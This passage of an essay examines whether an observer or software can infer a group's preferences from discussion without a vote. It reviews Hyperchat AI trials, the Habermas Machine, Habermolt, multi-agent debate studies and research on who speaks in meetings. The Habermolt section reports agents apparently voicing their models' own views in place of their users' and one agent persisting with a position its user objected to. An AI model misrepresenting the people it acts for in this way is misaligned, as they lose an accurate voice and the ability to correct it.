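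This defence works well for Eli's objection, which concerns a fact that anybody who wants a shed has reason to care about. It works much less well for Ben's, because whether the garden has had its turn is a question of fairness. Fay can know exactly what the house spent last year and still think the garden should get the money. An observer who rejects the garden on these grounds is taking Ben's side because nobody happened to argue with him, not correcting a mistake of Fay's.

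An observer therefore has good reason to use the arguments to rule out options that can't work, after checking the facts and giving members a chance to reply. The observer still needs to know which of the remaining options members prefer. If the council confirms that the house can't get a permit, the housemates must choose between the roof and the garden, and the observer can only find out which one Ana, Ben and Chloe prefer by asking them.

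## Software that follows a discussion and states the outcome

Seven housemates can easily ask one another for a second choice, but in a single conversation among several hundred people, most would never get a turn. For groups this large, developers have built software that follows what people say or write and produces one result. Some programs infer the choice directly from the discussion. Others turn the discussion into rankings and count those as if people had voted.

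### One conversation in many rooms

Conversational Swarm Intelligence, also called Hyperchat AI, comes closest to deciding by reading a discussion. People type messages to one another, a language model estimates what they support, and nobody votes. Unanimous AI makes the system and led all the trials of it described here, several with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University.

The software splits a large group into chat rooms of about four to seven people, since conversation tends to break down in bigger groups. A language-model agent in each room picks out the points people make and passes them to an agent in another room, which adds them to that room's chat as an ordinary contribution.

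At first each agent passed summaries to a neighbouring room. In later versions a central program tracks what every room has heard and sends each one the new point most likely to challenge its prevailing opinion, so a room that had come to favour the shed would soon hear about the leak. This should stop rooms from agreeing too early, but it also means that the program steers the discussion it is reading. If the program never passes on a good argument, only the room where somebody made it will hear it.

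### From messages to a number

Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) explain how the software gets an answer from the discussion in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*. Groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans had about five minutes to predict each of 56 professional games. They chose which team would beat the spread, a handicap that bookmakers set to make the two sides roughly even bets. They also chose whether the group should risk 10 or 20 points on that team, which gave them four options.

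A language model reads each person's messages and divides 100 per cent of support among the four options. It considers which team the person favours, how they respond to a challenge and whether they change their mind. Someone who sounds certain and gives good reasons gets more support on a 20-point option than someone who hesitates. The program then averages these figures over the whole group. If *w* is the share of the group's support that an option receives, the result is

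forecast = −2 × *w*(A, 20 points) − 1 × *w*(A, 10 points) + 1 × *w*(B, 10 points) + 2 × *w*(B, 20 points)

A negative number means the group has picked team A, and a positive number means team B. The researchers treated anything between −0.08 and 0.08 as a toss-up.

This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose three fans mildly favour team A and two are certain of team B. If the software assigns each person's support entirely to one option, *w* is 0.6 for A at 10 points and 0.4 for B at 20 points. The forecast is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, so the group picks B, although A would have won a vote by three to two. That may be sensible if the confident fans know more about basketball. In a shared house, it would let two insistent people outweigh three easy-going ones, the inequality that worried Krick.

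The rule also works only when the options lie along a scale, as forecasts ranging from a narrow win to a wide one do. There is no useful midpoint between a shed and a garden, so the program would need a different rule for the housemates, such as choosing the option with the most support.

While they talk, participants can see a graph of the current support and its average. It covers only their own room at first, then one or two others, and finally the whole group, so that an early lead has less influence. People can object if the average looks wrong, so the graph serves as a kind of confirmation step. But because it shows totals, Fay would have no easy way to notice if the software had counted her "I suppose" as firm support for the garden.

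Rosenberg and colleagues don't report asking participants after a discussion which option they supported, so readers can't tell how often the software correctly identified an individual's preference.

### Taking part and feeling heard

The earliest trial, reported in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a Pilot Study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2023), measured how much people contributed. About 25 people discussed ten questions, half of them in an ordinary chat room and half in five linked rooms. Most of the questions were chess puzzles, and two were about the ethics of AI. The average person made 9.48 contributions in the linked rooms and 7.28 in the single room.

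Participation also became slightly more even, with variance falling 7.2 per cent. But the standard deviation in the linked rooms was 9.4, about as large as the average, so participation was still very uneven. The researchers didn't report whether the linked rooms found better chess moves.

*Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) compares discussion in a single chat room with discussion in 15 linked rooms. Two groups of about 75 people imagined working for a company with far too many traffic cones or toilet plungers. They had 12 minutes to think of new products to make from them and identify the best ideas. Each group did one task in the single room and the other in the linked rooms, with the order of the formats reversed between groups. Of the 147 people who completed a survey, 75 per cent preferred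 the linked rooms, and more than 80 per cent felt more heard in them.

Those figures measure how people felt about the session, since nobody rated the ideas. Both trials also changed two things at once, by splitting people into small rooms and by linking those rooms with agents. People get more chances to speak in a room of five than in a room of 75, with or without agents. A fairer test would compare the linked rooms with small rooms that have no agents.

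### Gumballs, football and baseball

Other trials checked the group's answer against the facts. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) showed 241 people a photograph of a jar of gumballs and gave them ten possible totals to choose from. When people answered a survey on their own, the average individual was off by 55 per cent, and the average of all their answers was off by 25 per cent. When they discussed the question for four minutes in 47 linked rooms, the estimate the software drew from the conversation was off by 12 per cent. The trial used only one jar, however, so luck could explain much of the difference between the two group estimates.

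In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 people chose a fantasy football team every week for 11 weeks, filling five positions within a fixed budget. A fantasy team scores points according to how its players perform in real games. The teams they chose by discussion averaged 86.8 points, compared with 74.2 for teams made up of the most popular choices in a survey.

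The discussion and the survey chose the same player 40 times out of 55. In the other 15 cases, the discussion's choice did better 13 times. But the survey was a weak comparison because it combined people's choices one position at a time. Someone might pick a cheaper quarterback to afford a better running back, and taking the most popular player at each position ignores such tradeoffs. The survey's teams scored less than the median individual's 77.2 points.

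In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in an Authentic Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), groups of 20 to 25 fans predicted the winners and winning margins of 59 baseball games. The researchers classed a prediction as high-confidence if the average winning margin that the software drew from the conversation was at least 1.5 runs.

| Type of prediction | Games | Correct | Expected from betting odds |
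|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 27 | 78% | 57% |
| Low confidence | 32 | 41% | 53% |

Overall, the groups got about 34 of the 59 games right, or 58 per cent, when the odds implied about 55 per cent. The software was therefore hardly better than the bookmakers at picking winners, but it was much better at identifying which of the group's predictions to trust. Only counting who favoured which team would have left out the margins, although a ballot could have asked for those too.

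In the basketball trial, six of the 56 forecasts were toss-ups and the groups got 31 of the other 50 right, or 62 per cent. Guessing would do that well about 6 per cent of the time. The 43 people who took part in at least 12 forecasts also made individual predictions before each discussion, and these were right 52 per cent of the time on average.

Rosenberg and colleagues also report that accuracy rose to 68 per cent when they left out the quarter of games that people had discussed most slowly. They take this as evidence that lively discussion produces better forecasts. They left out only 12 games, and the participants had predicted five of those correctly. If the pace of discussion made no difference, a gap at least this large between slow and fast games would still occur about one time in six.

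In the baseball results, faster discussion went with more accurate high-confidence predictions (88 per cent correct, compared with 64 per cent for slower discussion) but less accurate low-confidence ones (31 per cent, compared with 47).

These sports trials didn't compare the software with a vote held straight after the same discussion, which is the comparison that matters most here. The surveys in the football trial and the individual predictions in the basketball trial both came before people had talked. If talking improves people's judgement, a vote at the end might have done as well as the software.

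### An observer that joins in

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent that follows the chat, looks for gaps in what people know, searches the internet and reports what it finds without being asked. Rooms of four or five baseball fans made forecasts with and without the agent, and the software read each room's forecast from the chat as before.

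Rooms with the agent picked the right winner 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for rooms without it. The agent made no reliable difference when rooms predicted the total number of runs the two teams would score. On that question, rooms with and without the agent did worse than the betting odds implied, and the researchers suspect that the fans were mostly guessing. Software can't draw knowledge from a discussion if nobody in it has that knowledge, and supplying facts from outside didn't help here either.

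Before a game between San Francisco and Boston, people in one room doubted San Francisco's pitching. After the agent reported that the team's pitcher had done well recently, they still favoured Boston, but only slightly. Boston won by two runs, which was within the range they had settled on. The researchers designed the agent to offer evidence and not opinions, but evidence for one side also sways people. If a program did this for the housemates, its choice of what to look up could change the preferences that it later reported as theirs. The permit rules would help everybody, unlike a list of reasons to want a garden.

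### Software that fills in the rankings

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, reads opinions and chooses a result in separate steps. Participants write their views on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might share. The system predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule. Participants can criticise a draft, and the software then revises it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a large British study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

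The software still chooses between drafts by inference, because the rankings are predictions. But the rankings give every participant the same weight, however insistent or shy. The participants also judged the finished statements themselves, which gives the developers information that a basketball score can't.

Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website where people don't have to be present for a discussion. An AI agent interviews a user and saves what it learns in a text file called its memory. The agent periodically checks the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user's views. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the statements that agents have proposed.

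| System | What people provide | What the software infers for each person | How the group's result is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperchat AI | Messages in a live chat | Shares of support for the options | Weighted average |
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions and criticisms | A ranking of draft statements | Voting rule |
| Habermolt | An interview, perhaps on another topic | An opinion and a ranking of statements | Voting rule |

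Habermolt uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that can pick a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose nine agents rank three statements. Four rank them X, Y, Z; two rank them Y, Z, X; and three rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4.

The method finds chains of victories from one statement to another and gives each chain the strength of its weakest link. X beats Y directly with a strength of 7. Y can reach X only through Z, by victories of 6 and 5, so that chain has a strength of 5. X reaches Z through Y with a strength of 6, and Z beats X directly with a strength of 5. X wins because it has the stronger chain against both rivals. In effect, the result sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities, Z's victory over X.

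A discussion on Habermolt has no fixed end. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents reconsider it, and then recalculates the winner. The group's official position can therefore change without any member knowing. Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email shows each user one recent action to review.

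### What went wrong on Habermolt

Agents that relied on memory wrote suspiciously similar opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Those written from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity doesn't seem to come from one model. Agents with longer files on their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

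The researchers suspect that the agents were expressing the models' own views instead of the users'. The evidence is suggestive, but there were only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the measure compares embeddings, which Blair and colleagues showed can respond more to wording than to position. Some agents may have been expressing different views in the same style. If the researchers are right, though, a discussion among 54 agents may contain far fewer than 54 independent opinions, and a large majority among them could mean very little.

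Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform, only eight had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but people seldom visit the website, so their silence is much weaker evidence of consent than silence in a meeting.

The corrections that users did make show what the agents got wrong. Some agents overstated a view, and one user changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others left out half of a position. One user responded to a passage of expert prose with "I don't even know what this is saying". Another objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent admitted this in its new draft but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

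A successful correction changes the agent's memory, which affects only what the agent does later. The platform doesn't fix similar mistakes in discussions the agent has already joined, so the more an agent has done for someone, the more there is to correct by hand.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. The researchers had two language models judge statements from ten discussions on how well they represented the agents and how easily somebody could act on them. Of the ten methods compared, Habermolt produced the most representative winners, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for usability. A score of 2 means the statement gives a direction without naming who should do what. For example, the housemates could all agree that the house should look after its shared spaces, but the person placing the order still wouldn't know what to buy.

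The judges scored representation without asking the people whom the agents represented, and their scores are uncertain. When the researchers asked a model for a more specific statement, one judge estimated that the agents would prefer it to a standard version in 26 per cent of clear cases, and the other estimated 87 per cent.

### When AI agents debate one another

Testing ways of ending a discussion is much cheaper when all the speakers are AI agents. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents discuss test questions and changed only how they settled on an answer. Under consensus, each agent marked whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when enough agents agreed. Under voting, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on one another's answers.

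The table gives average scores out of 100 for a small and a large version of Llama 3, a 2024 model that is far weaker than today's best.

| Test | Small model, vote | Small model, consensus | Large model, vote | Large model, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Expert science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
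| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| Reasoning in several steps (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for questions of knowledge and voting for questions of reasoning. With the small model, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on the three reasoning tests. About two thirds of that lead came from the murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow its instructions under consensus. The large model didn't have this trouble, and with it voting led by an average of only 4.4 points on the same tests, nearly all of it from reading comprehension. The advantage of consensus on knowledge questions was also smaller, falling from 2.8 points with the small model to 0.7 with the large one. The decision method evidently matters for some tasks,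 but these results are too weak to support a general rule.

The agents also agreed too easily. When allowed to approve any number of answers, they often approved all of them, and on the general knowledge test 59 per cent of discussions reached the five-round limit without a decision. If everyone builds on the first speaker's answer, an observer has few answers to choose from. Having each agent write its own answer before seeing the others' improved accuracy on StrategyQA, the only test where the researchers tried it.

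*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis that became publicly available in July 2026, adds an observer who decides, which neither of the previous methods uses. After three rounds of discussion, each agent writes a final answer, and a new, neutral agent reads these and composes the group's answer. This judge and the voting methods did better than consensus on tasks that needed logic, but worse on tasks that needed knowledge.

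The judge worked from the final answers, not the discussion. Kaesberg also tried giving judges and voters more information, including the full discussion, and it made little difference. For problems like these, an observer may learn nearly everything from a clear closing statement by each speaker. People in meetings seldom give one, and the housemates didn't.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies containing 151 systems in which AI agents debate. A judge had the final authority in 39.1 per cent of the systems, usually after reading the whole debate. When the researchers sorted the systems by the method that produced the answer, 46.4 per cent used a majority vote and 13.4 per cent had a judge evaluate the arguments. They conclude that most designers chose voting out of convention, without comparing it systematically with the alternatives.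 The review excludes debates with human participants, so the judges read only arguments from AI agents, which had no stake in the result.

### A correct answer is not a group's wish

Most of these trials score a system by whether its answer was correct, so a system can score well even when it misreports the group's view. If most of a group expects team A to win, but the software reports team B as the group's prediction and team B wins, the trial counts this as a success.

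Reporting a group's view accurately is different from forecasting well. In the 32 baseball games where the groups had low confidence, their predictions were right 41 per cent of the time. A program that announced the opposite of each prediction would have been right 59 per cent of the time, but it would have misreported the group in every game. Similarly, housemates who leaned towards a shed would not accept a program that bought them a garden for that reason.

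Combining opinions also works differently when there is a fact to find. Suppose each person's guess at the number of gumballs is the true number *T* plus an error. The average guess is then *T* plus the average error. If people err independently and are as likely to guess too high as too low, the average error tends to shrink as the group grows, so the average guess gets closer to *T*.

Preferences have no true value *T* to estimate. Dev's wish for a sound roof is part of what the method is supposed to find, not a mistaken estimate of what the household wants, and averaging it away would lose it. Giving confident people extra weight is hard to justify for the same reason. A confident fan may know something about tonight's pitcher, but however confident Ana is, she doesn't know better than Fay what Fay would like.

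The AI debates have the same limitation. A judge gets full marks for naming the right murderer even if it overrules all three agents, but an observer choosing a purchase for seven housemates fails if they overrule all seven, even if the purchase is sensible.

The forecasting trials are still relevant evidence for questions of fact, such as whether the council will grant a permit or how fast the leak is growing. They give no information about how to choose between a roof and a garden once everyone agrees on the facts.

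Testing how well the software reads a group's opinions would require the members' own rankings. Each person would rank the options privately at the end of the discussion, before seeing the software's reading. The researchers would then apply the same aggregation rule to the members' rankings and the software's, and count how often the winner was the same, especially when opinion was close. In the basketball trial, Rosenberg and colleagues asked every fan for a prediction before the discussion. Asking again afterwards would have added one question per game and shown how well the software had read the fans' opinions.

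## Silence and unequal participation

Testing software against members' private rankings requires a ranking from every member, but nobody has to give one in a discussion. Gus, one of the housemates, has said nothing about the shed, the roof or the garden. An observer who decides for the group has to assume either that what he wants can be inferred from his silence or that his wishes won't change the result.

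### What a silent member might want

Gus could have kept quiet for at least six reasons.

| Why Gus said nothing | What follows about his ranking |
|---|---|
| He agrees with Ana, Ben and Chloe | He puts the shed first |
| He doesn't care what the house buys | Any choice suits him |
| He defers to people who know more about roofs | He may have a ranking, but would accept theirs |
| He is uncertain | He has no settled ranking yet |
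| He is afraid of a row with Ana | He probably doesn't put the shed first |
| He was out of the room | Nothing |

An observer who counts silence as support treats all six cases like the first. The reason for a member's silence doesn't matter under Urfalino's rule of apparent consensus, but it does matter to an observer who claims to know what the members want.

Software may not be able to tell silence from absence. *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (Kim, 2025) analysed an online Deliberative Poll of young Americans held in 2021. The platform logged speech only if it came through the microphone and others could hear it. On the first day, 61 of 589 participants had no logged speech, about one in each group of ten. Someone with a broken microphone would have scored zero, the same as someone who chose to stay quiet.

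Silence is evidence of a preference only if people who want different things stay quiet at different rates. Suppose an observer initially thinks Gus is equally likely to prefer the shed or the roof. Supporters of the shed stay quiet 60 per cent of the time, because others have already made their case, and supporters of the roof stay quiet 30 per cent of the time. Gus's silence then raises the probability that he prefers the shed from 50 to 67 per cent. If supporters of the roof are nervous and instead stay quiet 80 per cent of the time, his silence lowers that probability from 50 to 43 per cent.

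### One discussion, two group preferences

Suppose an observer somehow learns exactly how the other six housemates rank the options, and that the council will allow a shed after all.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Shed | Roof | Garden |
| Ben | Shed | Roof | Garden |
| Chloe | Shed | Garden | Roof |
| Dev | Roof | Shed | Garden |
| Eli | Roof | Garden | Shed |
| Fay | Garden | Roof | Shed |

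Only Gus's ranking is missing. He might rank the options as Fay does or as Ana does, and nothing he has said makes either more likely. The next table shows how many housemates would prefer each option in every pairing.

| Pairing | If Gus ranks as Fay does | If Gus ranks as Ana does |
|---|---|---|
| Roof against shed | Roof, 4 to 3 | Shed, 4 to 3 |
| Roof against garden | Roof, 4 to 3 | Roof, 5 to 2 |
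| Shed against garden | Shed, 4 to 3 | Shed, 5 to 2 |

In the first case, a majority prefers the roof to each of the other options. In the second, four of the seven rank the shed first, so a majority prefers it to both of the others.

The discussion is the same in both cases, so an observer who relies on it alone must announce the same result in both. If the right result is the option that a majority prefers to every other, the observer is wrong in at least one case. Choosing at random can't give the observer a better than even chance of being right in both cases, because an observer who announces the roof with probability *p* is right with probability *p* in the first case and at most 1 − *p* in the second.

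The proof depends on that standard of what is right. If the housemates cared only about first choices, the shed would lead in both cases, 3–2–2 in the first and 4–2–1 in the second. But Gus could still tie the roof with the shed, at three each, by putting the roof first.

The observer in this example hasn't misread anybody and knows far more than the real discussion reveals. The same problem would remain with a better language model or a more attentive chair until somebody learned more about Gus.

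### The veto that few members can use

In principle, Gus could have stopped the shed with a single objection, but Krick argues that this supposed veto is usually weak. By the time a chair sums up, several members have endorsed the emerging proposal, and each endorsement makes disagreement harder. The group expects people to have raised any serious concern earlier, so someone who objects at the end without a new argument is likely to meet with contempt.

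Those who can withstand that pressure are mostly powerful members, or loners who depend less on the group. Krick cites a study of the World Trade Organization by Claus-Dieter Ehlermann and Lothar Ehring, who found that members differ in their ability to keep up a veto. A country that opposes a decision alone can become isolated, and arguably only large members can bear that for long. In expert committees, people who argue well and have the right manner have the advantage.

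Krick thinks nobody has a veto if the group can fall back on a majority vote and is willing to use it. In June 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, threatened both to call a vote on the presidency of the European Commission and to veto the choice. The two threats contradicted each other because a vote would be decided by qualified majority. The European Council voted, and the decision passed despite opposition from Cameron and the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán.

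Keeping quiet is often the sensible choice for ministers in the Council of the European Union. *The Opacity of Consensus* (Novak, 2011) draws on 45 interviews with Council members between 2006 and 2008. The Council had published its votes since 1993, and about 80 per cent of the decisions that needed only a qualified majority had passed since then without recorded opposition. Yet the interviewees said that the presidency, the country chairing the talks, stopped negotiating as soon as it had that majority.

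During the talks, ministers gained from being vague. If a minister openly supported a proposal, the presidency had no reason to offer concessions, and if the minister openly opposed it, the presidency would look for support elsewhere. Some representatives therefore took a hard line in full session while hinting in private that they could be won over.

A minister who records a vote against a measure that passes could look like a failed negotiator at home, have a harder time getting the law through at the national level, and face a less helpful presidency next time. Novak (2013), in *The Silence of Ministers*, describes staying silent as a strategy for avoiding blame.

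Publicity made the silence worse. A member of the Council's secretariat told Novak that broadcasting sessions on the internet deterred the losing side from voting against measures, and ministers moved their bargaining to the lunch break. The presidency relied on private meetings to find out where countries stood. An observer who saw only the public session would have missed much of what mattered. The interviews can't show how many of the unopposed decisions had hidden opponents. Ministers also have voters and journalists to worry about, while Gus has only the housemates he lives with.

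Pritzlaff-Scheele looked for hidden minorities in 60 hours of video from eight political committees and two faculty board meetings, with 16 to 28 people present. In one committee, two members made opposing proposals, and after about seven minutes a third suggested doing both. Members spent the next 22 minutes offering slight variations on this compromise before the chair said everyone seemed to agree. Nobody objected, but objecting would have been hard after so many endorsements.

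At one of the faculty boards, a member repeatedly argued that an agreement with a new graduate school should require newly appointed professors to teach there. The chair disagreed, and others took sides. The chair then asked for votes against the agreement and for abstentions, saw none, and declared it passed unanimously. The recording shows that the board was divided, but not whether anybody had changed their mind.

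Because silent opponents are hard to detect in real meetings, Pritzlaff-Scheele also analysed 50 group experiments with 210 participants. The groups, most of which had five members, had eight minutes to agree unanimously on three questions about regulating banks and markets. Each person played a role, such as a Social Democrat or a finance manager, and earned between 8 and 18 euros depending on how well the decisions suited that role. Sixty-two per cent of the groups openly switched to majority voting for at least one question.

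Pritzlaff-Scheele concludes that real committees also contain a minority that stays silent. That is plausible, but the experiments can't establish it. The researchers gave the participants conflicting aims and paid them to pursue those aims, so disagreement was inevitable. The participants were also short of time and had no future meetings to worry about, which may be why they were willing to show their disagreement.

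### Who does the talking

People don't fall silent at random, so even a large group's discussion may give a skewed picture of its members' wishes. The way a group decides also affects who speaks. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports an experiment with 470 people in 94 groups of five. Each group discussed how to share out money that its members would earn later, then decided by secret ballot. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in the group and whether the decision needed a majority or unanimity.

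If everybody had talked equally, each person would have had 20 per cent of the talking time. The table gives the average percentages for the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 13.0 | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 16.3 | 24.0 | 17.3 |
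| 4 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

A woman alone among four men spoke much less than her share under majority rule, but nearly her full share when the decision had to be unanimous. A man alone among four women also spoke more under unanimity, taking far more than his share of the conversation. Karpowitz and colleagues think that people in a minority speak up more when the group needs every vote. Each average is rough because it comes from only six to ten groups, but the overall pattern was statistically significant.

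Participants also privately named the most influential person in their group, and those who had talked more received more votes. In groups that decided by majority rule, the only woman in a group of men never received the most votes.

Karpowitz and colleagues found that whether a person's initial preference matched the majority's made no significant difference to how much they spoke, and the gap between men and women remained when this was taken into account. The quieter women were therefore probably not holding back just because others had already expressed their views, and an observer shouldn't assume that a quiet woman agrees with the men who are talking.

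All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, and the pattern may differ in other groups. They also voted at the end, so the vote of a woman who had hardly spoken still counted as much as anyone else's. She would have lost that protection if an observer had decided from the discussion. The observer's rule for deciding would also have affected the discussion. Housemates who know that one objection can block a purchase may talk differently from housemates who expect the observer to follow the majority.

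Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that when a group had few women and decided by majority rule, the women suffered a negative balance of interruptions, which contributed to their loss of influence in their own eyes and in others'. The balance became positive under unanimity or when the group had more women.

Women may speak less even when nobody interrupts them. In *Who Does the Talking Here?*, Hardt, Mayer and Rincke (2024) put 1,368 German students into teams of four to solve business problems over an audio link. Students earned a bonus for a problem only if all four members marked the right answer, so everyone gained when a knowledgeable member spoke. In teams of two men and two women, the men still said almost 70 per cent more words than the women. Hardt and colleagues found no sign that hostility or interruptions were responsible.

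The researchers had recruited men and women with similar school grades, which they used as a measure of skill. In the mixed teams, men with lower grades talked significantly more than women with higher grades. An observer who assumed that people who talk more know more would have given too much weight to the men with lower grades.

Kim found similar gaps in the Deliberative Poll, despite the automated moderation. Men spoke 34 per cent longer than other participants on the first day and 54 per cent longer on the second. White participants and those educated beyond the undergraduate level also spoke longer. People without a degree who weren't studying for a bachelor's were more likely than undergraduates to say nothing on the first day, although those who did speak talked slightly longer. These characteristics explained only a small part of the variation, so an observer can't use a person's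 sex, race or education to predict whether they will speak.

The people who talked most didn't consistently persuade the others. Kim tested eleven definitions of social advantage and found that, depending on the definition, a group's average opinion moved towards the initial view of its advantaged members 48 to 58 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. An observer who gave more weight to longer speeches could therefore be swayed more by the most talkative members than the group was.

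### Drawing people out

The simplest remedy is to invite each member to speak, which would help if Gus were shy or thought nobody cared what he wanted. Invitations could also even out participation in groups with a boss, and software or a machine might make them. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, an experiment from 2025, measured how far each person's speaking time and number of turns were from the group's average. Those measures can't show whether the observer would learn more, because a subordinate can speak for an equal share of the time without saying anything the boss would dislike.

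An invitation to speak does little to help someone who is afraid, since the others will hear the answer. It can also turn the procedure into a vote. If the observer asks each housemate to choose the shed, the roof or the garden, and then counts the answers, the housemates have voted by Krick's definition. Asking them what else the house should consider would not be a vote. Novak likewise treats asking every member in turn for a position as a form of formal voting, which is one reason the Council doesn't do it.

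Members can write to the observer privately instead. Gus might admit that he dislikes the shed, or explain that he works nights and couldn't sleep through a roof repair. Private messages reduce the fear of offending people, but not the incentive to bargain. The Council's representatives were strategic in private meetings too. If Gus and everyone else only name their first choices, the process becomes a secret ballot.

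The online platform Common Ground for Action combines several of these remedies. A trained moderator encourages everyone to take part in a text chat, where nobody can interrupt. Participants report their preferences before they discuss each option, see only the totals, and can change their answers at any time. At the end, the group adopts the actions that at least 75 per cent of participants support, provided those supporters can also accept the drawbacks.

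Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2019), in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, studied more than 1,600 people in 275 online sessions and found no significant overall difference in how much men and women took part. Non-white participants and the oldest participants contributed less, though most of the differences were small. The researchers hadn't assigned people to sessions at random, and many participants were students or volunteers, so the sessions' design may not fully explain the result. Alexandra Cirone's study of 1,541 people on another platform, described in LSE's *Gender dynamics in online deliberation* (2025), found a persistent gap between men's and women's engagement, so moving a discussion online is evidently not enough by itself to equalize participation.

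Common Ground for Action fits Krick's definition of voting, with a threshold of 75 per cent. An observer who used it wouldn't need to infer anyone's preference from the chat. The discussion would still help change people's minds and improve the options.

### Equal weights and missing answers

An observer can also give equal weight to each person instead of each remark, without intervening in the discussion. This stops Ana from gaining influence by repeating herself. On the first day of Kim's poll, participants spoke for 208 seconds on average, but one spoke for 1,069. Counting arguments instead of seconds would hardly have reduced this imbalance, because people who spoke longer also tended to make more arguments (the correlation was 0.95).

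Giving everyone equal weight can't help the 61 people who said nothing, because the observer has no positions to count for them. It also can't undo the discussion's influence on the participants. If Ana's enthusiasm kept the others from thinking of a fourth option, nobody will have mentioned it.

An observer who treats silence as missing data at least avoids recording it as support. Kim treated "No opinion" answers in a survey this way. A discussion has no such option, so the observer can't tell silent people who have no opinion from those who are hiding one.

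The observer must still decide how to treat people who say nothing. Suppose 300 of 700 people support a proposal and 400 oppose it, but 70 per cent of the supporters speak and only 40 per cent of the opponents do. The observer hears 210 people in favour and 160 against. Leaving out the 330 silent people makes support look like 57 per cent, when it is 43 per cent. The observer can safely say only that support lies between 30 per cent, if every silent person is opposed, and 77 per cent, if every silent person is in favour.

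Statisticians often narrow such a range by giving extra weight to people from groups that answered less often. If women were half as likely to speak as men, the observer could give each woman who spoke double weight. This works only if the silent women want much the same as the women who spoke. If they stayed silent because they disagreed, the correction gives more weight to opinions they don't share.

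Another remedy is to wait to decide until enough people have taken part, but a fixed threshold is a poor guide. Five of the seven housemates named an option, which would meet a two-thirds requirement. Even the observer who knew the complete rankings of six housemates, 86 per cent of the house, couldn't tell whether the shed or the roof had a majority.

Comparing the number of missing preferences with the size of the lead shows whether silent members could change the result. Let *L* be one option's lead over another among the people whose preference is known, and *m* the number of people whose preference is unknown. If *L* is greater than *m*, the leader stays ahead even if all the missing people favour the other option. In a group of ten with one silent member, a lead of 6 to 3 is safe, but a lead of 5 to 4 could end in a tie.

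In the housemates' actual discussion, Ana, Ben and Chloe argued for the shed and Dev for the roof, which gives the shed a lead of two. Eli, Fay and Gus have not said which they prefer. Because the three of them could overturn that lead, the observer should not decide yet. Eli and Fay both turn out to prefer the roof, which makes it three each and leaves the choice to Gus.

If the observer refuses to decide, the roof goes on leaking. A threshold favours whoever is content with things as they are, and someone who expects to lose could stay silent to prevent a decision. The observer can settle the matter by asking Gus whether he would rather have the shed or the roof. That is close to a vote with one ballot, but it is much less trouble than balloting the whole house, and it supplies the one preference the result depends on.

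### When unequal influence is fair

These remedies assume that every member should count equally. Some groups reject that assumption, as some of the French medicines experts did. Krick thinks deciding without a vote can suit such groups and committees with an open hierarchy, where employers sit with their employees. If Dev were a roofer, it would be sensible for the others to trust his estimate of how fast the leak was growing.

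Differences in what people have at stake can also justify unequal influence. If water is coming in over one housemate's bed, that person arguably has a stronger claim to influence than someone who would merely enjoy a garden. Ehlermann and Ehring argue on more practical grounds that there is little point in the World Trade Organization adopting a decision its largest members oppose, because those members usually have to carry it out for it to have any effect.

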